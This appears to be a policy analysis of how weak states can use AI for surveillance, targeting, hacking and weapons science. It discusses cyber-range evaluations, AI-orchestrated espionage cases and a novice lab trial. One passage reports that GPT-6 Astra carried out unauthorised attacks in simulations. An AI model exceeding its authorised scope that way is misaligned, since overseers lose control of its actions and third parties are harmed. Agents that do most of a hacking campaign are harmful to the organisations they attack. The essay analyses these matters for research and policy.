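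Transcribing and translating intercepted calls is a less dramatic use of AI than choosing targets, but it may matter most to a weak state. An intelligence service that records ten thousand calls a day and has six translators ignores nearly all of those calls. A downloaded model could turn every call into searchable text without any foreign company knowing, at least in languages it handles well. Translation mistakes could then put the wrong person on a list. If the service rents the model instead, the provider can intervene. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' calls on Microsoft's servers.

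Ordinary AI already contributes to killing, and rules designed around mass-casualty weapons mostly do not cover it. The known cases do not show that the personal data inside commercial models has made much difference. A state gains more from having a source of data for the model to analyse, such as control of a telephone network or a contract for satellite images. Most governments already control the networks their own citizens use, but few control those of a foreign enemy. Cheap analysis is therefore likely to strengthen weak states against their own populations sooner than against foreign armies.

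### How the three compare

Guided drones are the cheapest to start with, since each costs hundreds or a few thousand dollars and an army can buy ten to try them. Targeting software ranges from a free image-recognition model to a contract for hundreds of millions of dollars. A city camera network can't do its job at a similarly small scale, but a poor government can borrow the money to buy one.

The order changes when these systems are ranked by how much the buyer depends on the seller. A drone already in the warehouse will fly no matter what its manufacturer decides, but an army at war uses up its stock within weeks and needs new software as jamming changes. Camera networks tie the buyer to one company for repairs and upgrades, and to a bank for the loan. Large targeting systems depend most on foreign suppliers, because they need images, and often software, from abroad every day.

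| Product | Price of a useful start | Dependence on the seller | Proof of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided drones | Lowest | Lowest for drones in stock | Strongest, though the gain from AI itself is uncertain |
| Targeting software | Low for basic image analysis, very high for a complete system | Highest | Moderate, and mostly from strong states |
| City camera networks | Highest, often on credit | High | Weakest |

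The systems with the most known buyers tend to have the weakest evidence that they work. Dozens of governments have bought camera networks, but there is hardly any independent evidence that these reduce crime. Small drones have been filmed destroying thousands of vehicles, so they clearly work, though it is unclear how much AI contributes. Targeting software has helped the United States, Israel and Ukraine find more targets more quickly. Those three have the sensors, analysts and weapons to act on the results, whereas a state that bought only the software would mostly find targets it could not reach.

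## How far can a model replace scarce experts in cyber operations and weapons science?

Breaking into a foreign ministry's network or developing a weapon normally takes a team of specialists, and technologically weak states have few of them. Some governments have made up for this shortage for a single purpose by buying spyware. A general-purpose model might do so across many kinds of work, because it has learned from much of what specialists have written. If lack of expertise is a weak state's main obstacle, a cheap source of expertise would remove it.

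The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, made a version of this argument about biology in July 2026. It pointed out that AI can lower barriers without advancing the science, since it may only have to reduce the expertise people need to use existing methods.

The argument assumes that a model can supply the kind of expertise the state lacks, and that nothing else is holding the state back. A model might have helped Libya's officials understand the documents they got from A. Q. Khan's network, but it could not have assembled their centrifuges.

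Nearly all the work in cyber operations takes place on computers, so a model can both give advice and do the work itself. In a weapons laboratory, a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Models will therefore probably replace hackers sooner than laboratory scientists.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. It usually gives a model ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens.

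Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower".

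In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, according to CAISI (2026). As of 25 November, AISI's blog listed no newer result for this network.

| Model | Weights | Result published | Finished the attack | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
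| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | April 2026 | Never | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | July 2026 | Never | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | Closed | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

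K3's single success matters most for a weak state, because K3 is the strongest model in the table that it could download. Ten attempts give only a rough idea of its success rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But attempts are cheap. AISI put the price of a full-length one at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. If K3 costs no more than Opus and really succeeds 10% of the time, ten attempts would cost at most $850, and the chance of at least one success would be:

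1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A real target would rarely allow ten attempts. AISI's network has no active defenders or security software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to full control, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a similar limit in a newer OpenAI model, which consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

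This limit protects some countries much more than others. Many governments run old software and have few security staff, so their networks probably resemble AISI's simulation more than a large American bank's network does. A technologically weak state might therefore be able to break into a neighbour's tax office even if it could not break into the Pentagon.

### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

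A state that wants to hack without an American or Chinese company watching needs an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models and put them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

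The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest normally require a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. The headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks. K3 did better, averaging 17 steps, just above Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier.

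AISI listed several limits to its study. It made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. It has only a few simulated networks, so its results for long attacks are weaker evidence than its results for single tasks. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or had trouble following a long plan.

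A more important limit for predictions is that the open-weight models had caught up only with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its results do not show whether open-weight models will repeat those improvements. K3's results suggest that they had not fully matched them by July. In 41 tests of turning a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 never gained the most serious kind of control over the target, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20.

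AISI's figures also give a rough idea of how much hacking ability a lag of a few months costs. In February it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measures length by how long a human expert would take. At that rate, a model four months behind could handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader could:

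2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55

The doubling time is uncertain, because AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved faster than the trend. Models may also get some answers right without the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Price is hardly an obstacle. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. The open-weight models' built-in safeguards also did little to hinder AISI's tests.

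### What hackers have done with AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the hackers they catch using their models. The uses Google described in early 2026 were fairly ordinary. APT42, an Iranian government group, used AI to look for official email addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The news site Security Affairs reported that UNC2970, a group linked to North Korea, used Google's Gemini to gather intelligence on its targets.

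By May, North Korean hackers were working on a larger scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that another North Korean group, APT45, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to AI to analyse known software flaws and check attack code. Google judged that the group could not practically have managed so much attack code without AI. Google also caught criminals with code for attacking a previously unknown flaw, and was highly confident that AI had helped them find the flaw and write the code. It may have stopped them before they used the code.

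OpenAI has been more cautious about what AI adds. In 2025 it found that most malicious users added AI to old methods and gained speed but no new offensive abilities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) still described people combining AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts.

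Anthropic's cases involve much more autonomy. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claimed that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individual hackers. One set of operators, whom Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They used AI for much of the work, from setting up servers to sorting stolen data. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government's technology authority, so weaker states are already among the victims.

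Criminals did similar things with far fewer resources. One hacker or small team linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

Small states with no record of hacking hardly appear among these cases. The companies link cyber attacks mainly to the governments of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Google also mentions Saudi Arabia, but for propaganda, in which it found that AI had produced no breakthrough. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a scam network apparently based in Cambodia, but this was organised crime rather than a government programme. A small state might also benefit from AI indirectly, by buying spyware from commercial vendors that use it, since such vendors were among the customers that Anthropic caught.

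The absence of small states from AI companies' misuse reports is weak evidence that they are not using AI to hack, because a company can report only what it detects on its own service. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it could not detect a government running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) noted that most documented misuse so far had involved closed models. That may be more because companies can monitor the use of closed models than because hackers prefer them.

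### People, infrastructure and organisation

The political scientist Max Smeets argued in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that acquiring tools does not give a state a serious military cyber force. He listed five things it needs: people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), other tools, infrastructure and an organisation. In his view, people matter most, and commentators pay too much attention to exploits. A cyber force needs analysts, linguists, lawyers and system administrators as well as hackers. It also needs computers to run operations from and realistic systems to rehearse them on. By 2022 many states had announced military cyber commands, but few had shown that they could disrupt anything with them.

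Smeets wrote before AI agents could carry out attacks, and agents help meet some of his five requirements more than others. They can write tools, look for flaws and do much of the routine work of an intrusion. The Russian operators also used AI to acquire and run part of their infrastructure, which Smeets counted among the difficult requirements. Agents weaken his argument more than a new supply of exploits would have, because they replace some of the labour as well as the tools.

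But in Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. That review is a large part of an intelligence service's job. A model can translate and summarise a hundred thousand stolen emails, but somebody has to know the foreign government well enough to judge which ones matter and whether to believe them.

An organisation also has to keep its agents under control. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a government's agent broke into a hospital network in the wrong country, the government would have to deal with the consequences even if it had not intended the attack.

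The state-linked cases cannot show whether agents make up for a missing organisation, because Russia, China, Iran and North Korea all had experienced hacking services before they had AI. The criminal cases are a better test, because the small groups that stole data from many companies had no ministry behind them. But criminals can attack whichever company is easiest, while a government usually has a specific aim, such as reading one minister's messages or switching off one power station on a particular day, and cannot substitute an easier target.

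Smeets's argument therefore still holds for precise disruption of well-defended targets, but it is much weaker for spying on poorly defended ones. A dozen competent people can plausibly do work that used to need several times as many, but a state without any would have trouble telling whether an operation had succeeded. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, Claude's reports sometimes listed login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check them.

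### A laboratory trial with novices

Models also do very well in written tests of weapons-related science. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said they scored up to 60% higher than its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. They help people plan experiments too. Non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

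Carrying out a plan is harder than writing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help with the practical work. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and none had spent more than two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

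The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and staff judged the results without knowing which participants had used a model.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

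Given that 6.6% of participants succeeded without models, that wide interval is consistent with a success rate of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17% with them. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely, but it doesn't show that models were useless. The researchers designed the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without models and 40% with them. Because so few succeeded, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only about a third of the time.

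Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although chance could explain the difference. They also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

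The participants' experience helps explain why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to do something with one's hands. Such hands-on skill is the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found so important in weapons design. The models also made frequent mistakes on one task, and the novices often lacked the background to notice them.

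### What a state programme has that novices lack

A state weapons programme would not have to rely on novices like these. It could employ trained biologists or chemists who already had the manual skills and could spot wrong answers and ask better questions. It could also give them years instead of eight weeks, and teach them to use the models properly. Participants in the trial had four hours of such training, and 40% of those given access to models never showed a model a picture of their work.

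Trained staff might gain more from a model than novices did, because they could act on good advice and ignore bad advice, or they might gain less because they already know much of the information it would provide. A weak state most likely has a few competent scientists with gaps in their knowledge and nobody nearby to ask. A model that fills those gaps could help them more than it would help a novice or a leading expert. The trial cannot test this because it included no such people.

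Newer models are another difference. Hong and colleagues wrote that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case for frontier models. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* found that AI agents consistently matched or beat PhD biologists on computer tasks that followed well-documented procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that required biological creativity. AISI has also said that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks when they had a model. Those successes do not necessarily contradict the trial, because they do not show how many novices would have succeeded without a model.

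The trial was also easier than a real programme in some ways. The organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one process. A government would have to do all of this itself and then turn a laboratory result into a usable weapon, probably in secret. It would also have to test its work, because a model's prediction that something will work cannot replace a test.

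### What developers have reported since

AI companies had begun to take precautions before the trial started. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies acted without proof that their models were dangerous. The trial's participants used Opus 4 and other models without the filters and still mostly failed.

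Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse described attempts by unnamed users to do research with Claude that could have led to biological weapons, as the American radio station WDBO reported. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, reviewed the report before publication and called its findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

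If Weber is right, at least one state programme considers these models worth using, which no trial with students could show. But an attempt to get help does not show how much help the user got, and biologists doing legitimate disease research may ask similar questions. Anthropic found no cyber or biological misuse of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, but someone might still misuse an equally capable model that no company monitors.

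Open-weight models remove much of that protection. Even with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in CAISI's comparison.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argued in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI coding agents could help people build or modify specialised biological models, and so avoid the safeguards on existing ones. Righetti was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, so he does not simply assume that models make novices dangerous. AISI reported in October 2026 that leaving dangerous material out of a protein model's training data was an effective safeguard, but might not survive fine-tuning.

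The evidence supports a narrower claim for weapons science than for hacking. A model can save a competent scientist time and fill gaps in a small team's knowledge, so it probably helps a state that already has a laboratory and some trained staff. Nothing published so far shows that it can give a weapons programme to a state that has neither. Most of the public evidence concerns biology, and there is much less on chemical weapons. For nuclear weapons, the shortage of enriched uranium and plutonium would remain however good the advice became.

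## What does a state still have to pay for once it has the model?

The US armed forces have more money and engineers than almost any other organisation, and they still struggle to put AI to use. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts the obstacles into eight groups. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, drew on his own service and on interviews with American officials, defence companies and people with experience of the war in Ukraine. His main case is drones that fly and make decisions without a pilot, which he considers among the hardest uses of military AI; software for analysts is easier to build and spread.

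He does not discuss poor states, so the last column of this table is an inference from his examples.

| Barrier | Example from the US military | For a poor state |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models for small onboard computers do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Heavier |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviation treated drones as helpers for helicopter pilots | Varies |
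| Bureaucracy | Replicator, a plan for thousands of cheap drones within two years, produced hundreds | Lighter |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Lighter |
| Industry | The country depends on China for batteries and rare earths | Heavier for producers, lighter for buyers |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter needed six more years of work after its first flight | Fewer rules, but fewer testers |
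| Integration | A drone that suited the infantry could not keep up with attack helicopters | Heavier |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Lighter, at a risk to civilians |

### Where a poor state has it easier

Old equipment has powerful defenders in the United States. Members of both parties lobbied for years to keep the Littoral Combat Ship, a warship with long-standing technical faults, because building it provided thousands of jobs. A country with no shipyards and a dozen ageing aircraft has fewer people whose wages or careers depend on keeping old equipment.

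A state with a weak technological base may also have fewer procurement laws. A president who can sign a contract without a committee's approval avoids many of Replicator's delays, though buying quickly can mean buying carelessly. Nigeria's parliament, for example, is still trying to establish basic facts about the camera network that the government ordered in 2010.

American rules limit the use of Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that these rules made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". That figure is hard to believe as an average, but a state without such rules can buy cheaper motors and batteries.

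A small army can persuade its staff to use a new tool more easily than a large army can, but it pays more per user to connect the tool to its systems. It could retrain all its analysts in a few weeks, whereas the Pentagon has to convince hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants that the tool is worth using. But connecting a model to a radio network costs much the same whether 15 analysts use it or 1,500.

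Armies in some poor states also resist change because their rulers fear a coup. Such a ruler may promote officers for loyalty and restrict what units tell each other, as Caitlin Talmadge described in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). That ruler may not want a system that gathers every unit's information in one place.

### Engineers who stay

Three engineers might be enough for a small unit to run a downloaded model, but the unit could have trouble keeping them. A Ukrainian drone and electronics maker told Steckler that its average worker earns $500 a month, while comparable American workers earn more than $5,000. Low wages make factory work cheap in a poor country, but a gap that large gives engineers who can find jobs abroad a strong reason to leave.

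A small country can lose most of its graduates to emigration. The economists Frédéric Docquier and Abdeslam Marfouk estimated that in 2000 more than 80% of university graduates from Guyana, Jamaica and Haiti lived in rich countries. Those figures are old and cover every profession. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's total, had left that year.

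A small team is fragile even when departures are fairly rare. If each of three engineers has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing at least one is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

In about two years out of three, the unit would have to train a successor. A coding agent may relieve part of the shortage by writing the software that links a model to a database and explaining error messages to junior technicians, though it is less help when the server it runs on has failed.

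### Local data

The United States has plenty of military data but has trouble using it. In 2024 the manager of an army AI programme said its data was "spread out all over the place" and had no labels identifying what each picture or recording contained. The navy was capturing only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced. A state with few sensors has less data to sort, but that also leaves it with less for training a model.

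Labelling can be cheap where wages are low. An army adapting an image-recognition model to local vehicles might label 100,000 objects in its drone pictures. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 830 hours and cost about $2,500 at $3 an hour. Checking every picture twice more would raise the total to $7,500. Getting the pictures costs far more, and so does finding people who can tell a rebel's pickup from a farmer's. Secrecy may also prevent the army from using commercial labelling firms.

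### Sensors, weapons and command

Hickey (2024) argued in *The GPT Dilemma* that general-purpose models make it cheaper to adapt civilian AI for military use, because a model that assists with medical diagnosis could also help sort casualties on a battlefield. Even a state that downloads a model for free must still pay the four conversion costs he listed: research for the military task, fitting the model to military hardware, testing it on that hardware, and making it work with existing defence systems.

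The US Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a project that got that fit wrong. From 2014 it paired its Shadow surveillance drones with Apache attack helicopters. Infantry units had valued the Shadow as a scout, but it launched too slowly for the Apache crews and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. The pilots were also too busy to deal with its faulty links to their cockpits. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war, yet the army continued the project until 2025.

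In Ukraine, engineers spend hours making new AI software work with each type of drone, and friendly units interfere with one another's radio signals. A poor army may have few digital systems to connect. If its patrols report to headquarters by telephone, a model cannot use those reports until somebody records and transcribes the calls.

### Testing

Testing accounts for 21% of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites. Before 2022, Ukraine needed one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since cut that to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This approach works because most of the drones are cheap and soldiers at the front find out within days whether they are any good. An army at peace cannot test its drones in combat, so it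 may not discover until a war starts that they cannot resist jamming.

Software for analysts is much cheaper to test. A translator who spends ten minutes on each call can check 1,000 machine transcripts in about a month. If 10% contain a serious mistake, the true rate is probably between 8% and 12%. But the translator must be competent, and the unit has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or starts listening to speakers of another dialect.

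### Training and doctrine

The US Army trains operators of its more advanced drones for at least a year. Its new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, and the Marine Corps has courses as short as two days. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot of small attack drones needs about three months to become minimally effective, so graduates of the American courses are probably still beginners.

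A state that has the model still needs doctrine, an army's agreed way of fighting, so that people know when to rely on the new tool. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, one captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using the system in combat. An intelligence service with a new translation model similarly needs a rule on whether a machine transcript is enough to justify an arrest or an air strike, and an officer who is accountable for mistakes.

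### Repairs and updates from abroad

A sanctioned buyer with no warranty needs spares, because AI servers break down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. That is roughly nine faults a year for every 100 chips, although some may have needed only a restart, and training is harder on chips than everyday use. At the same rate, the sixteen chips that run Kimi K3 would have one or two faults a year.

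A state has to keep paying for weapons and launch equipment, which wear out quickly. In Ukraine, the catapults that launch larger drones are scarce and fail after about twenty launches. Ukraine still needs Chinese parts for its drones after years of trying to replace them. A state with less industry would depend on foreign suppliers for nearly every part.

### A budget for a small analysis unit

Suppose a poor country's army wants to transcribe, translate and search intercepted calls without sending them abroad. It runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a free speech-recognition model on four H100 chips, one of them a spare. The hardware price is based on a rental rate of $17,500 per chip, and buying the chips would cost about the same when spread over four years. The other figures are assumptions, not supplier quotes. The army pays its engineers several times the local wage to discourage them from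 leaving.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Free downloads | $0 |
| Chips | Four at $17,500 | $70,000 |
| Power, cooling and storage | Includes a generator | $25,000 |
| Engineers | Three at $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Analysts and officers | Fifteen at $8,000 | $120,000 |
| Labelling and transcription | Four people at $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Integration | A $200,000 project spread over four years | $50,000 |
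| Testing and training | Courses, exercises and checks | $30,000 |
| Foreign repairs and support | Service contract and spare parts | $25,000 |
| **Total** | | **$430,000** |

People account for $230,000, or 53% of the total. Integration, testing and training add 19%, and chips and the equipment around them make up 22%. If the army would employ the analysts anyway, leaving out their pay reduces the total to $310,000, of which people, integration, testing and training still make up 61%.

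Which item costs the most depends on the model and on wages. If the army runs K3 on sixteen H200s, chips cost $420,000 instead of $70,000, the total rises to $780,000, and hardware becomes the largest item at 57%. A poor country pays lower wages but the same price for chips, so the common claim that people cost more than hardware can be wrong there if the country runs the biggest model.

A rich importer that hires three foreign engineers at $150,000 each would pay $790,000 with the smaller model, about three-quarters of it for people. Either version costs much less than one Bayraktar TB2 drone. Money is therefore a small obstacle to a unit of this size, and getting the engineers is a larger one.

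### Ding's argument about diffusion

A whole economy needs many thousands of engineers, even if one unit can get by with three. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology than from inventing it. A general-purpose technology has uses in nearly every industry, as electricity does. Ding told ChinaTalk that such a technology has an effect only if many complementary technologies in different sectors adapt to it. A factory that bought an electric motor, for example, gained little until it rearranged its machines.

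Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by putting new inventions to use across the economy, while the older view in political science is that they rise by dominating the newest industries. He tests his argument on past industrial revolutions, according to Meacci (2025) in *Technology and the rise of great powers*, a review of Ding's book. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries did not necessarily monopolise the best inventions, but spread them with the help of schools and training institutions that produced many ordinary engineers. Judged by how widely it puts inventions to use, China is weaker than its inventions suggest, according to Lawfare's summary of a paper Ding published in 2023.

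According to the theory, a technologically weak state loses little by not inventing AI, since even great powers have prospered by using technology invented elsewhere. But the theory is discouraging about how much such a state will benefit from a model it downloads, because it implies that a country with thousands of competent technicians will gain more from the same model than one with a single brilliant laboratory.

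His evidence comes from a few great powers, and AI may spread differently from electricity. A shopkeeper can ask a chatbot for advice without an engineer's help, so personal use could spread faster than use by companies and ministries. A government that wants only one capability also doesn't need AI to spread across its whole economy.

### Which countries use AI

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, according to Microsoft figures reported in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The rate was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 73.3%.

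Other rich importers were well behind the Emirates in generative AI use. Qatar reached 43.5% and Saudi Arabia 31.4%, close to the 33% in the United States, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*. The latest figures at hand for poor countries are from the first quarter. iAfrica's *South Africa Leads Africa in Generative AI Adoption* gives 10.1% for Nigeria, 8.7% for Kenya and less than 8% for Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia.

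Use among people who are online differs less than these numbers suggest. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South use the internet. Dividing that quarter's AI use by internet use gives:

27.5 ÷ 90.1 ≈ 31% in the North

15.4 ÷ 65.7 ≈ 23% in the South

Internet access therefore accounts for about half of the proportional gap. This is partly a result of Microsoft's method, which uses internet access to calculate its estimates. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, but use grew by nearly the same percentage in the North and the South, so the North's usage rate went from about 1.75 times the South's to 1.78 times.

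#### What the figures measure

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They scale up anonymous usage records from Microsoft's products to the whole population, adjusting for device ownership. They found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies.

Microsoft's measure of AI use counts a person who opened a chatbot once the same as one who uses it all day, as Forsal.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja* points out. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). That casts doubt on the 31% rise Microsoft reports in Iran's share of users since the first half of 2025. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* adds that the data leave out some new services and that Microsoft's next, wider count will probably raise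 China's figure.

The data also measure use of services, not national skill or company investment. They would include millions of schoolchildren over 15 asking for help with homework, but not an army running a downloaded model on its own servers.

The figures support Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it, since the United States ranked only 21st in the first quarter. They also fit the view that income and infrastructure matter. People in the South use AI relatively more for learning new skills, so it may help to fill the shortage that Ding emphasises. Nobody has yet shown that this produces more competent technicians.

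### Ukraine's fast adoption

Ukraine is the best evidence that adoption can be fast. It makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and has over thirty training centres for them. A company called The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 each. Ukraine's senior commanders at first dismissed small attack drones as crude, but changed their minds because of Russia's early advantage and demands from the front.

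The threat of defeat weakened the cultural, bureaucratic and political barriers on Steckler's list but did less to lower the others. Nearly every drone still needs a pilot, and the mix of foreign cloud services, Ukrainian data centres and computers near the front is already under strain as the army adds more AI. Complex weapons also took much longer to bring into use. The United States agreed to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters in May 2023, the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine's air force needed several more months to fly them consistently.

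Most weak states could not repeat even the part that Ukraine did quickly. Ukraine inherited aircraft, missile and engine factories from the Soviet Union, and its IT industry employed close to 300,000 people before the 2022 invasion. Its allies supplied money, weapons and cloud services. It could buy Chinese parts in bulk, and its engineers could test a change at the front within the same week. Ukraine is short of chips and advanced manufacturing, but it has never had the shortage of engineers that Malawi and Somalia have.

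### Concentrated talent in Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea have become good at a few things despite sanctions and poor economies. Iran's Shahed attack drone is so effective for its price that an American company, SpektreWorks, reverse-engineered it for the US military. SpektreWorks may have had only fifteen employees, and its copy was flying in combat less than a year after the company won a $30 million contract. A small team with a proven design and access to American suppliers can evidently do a great deal.

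North Korea has directed talented people into hacking. The government selects children who are good at mathematics, trains some of them as programmers and does not let them leave for better jobs. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated the North's cyber force at 6,800 people, and the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

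These programmes succeeded without broad diffusion of technology, but they still needed people and time. Iran had been making drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s. It also had many potential recruits. According to World Economic Forum figures from 2015, it produced about 234,000 engineering graduates a year, almost as many as the United States. North Korea has fewer, but it can assign them to a single task for their whole careers. A democracy could hardly do that, and few dictatorships control emigration so tightly.

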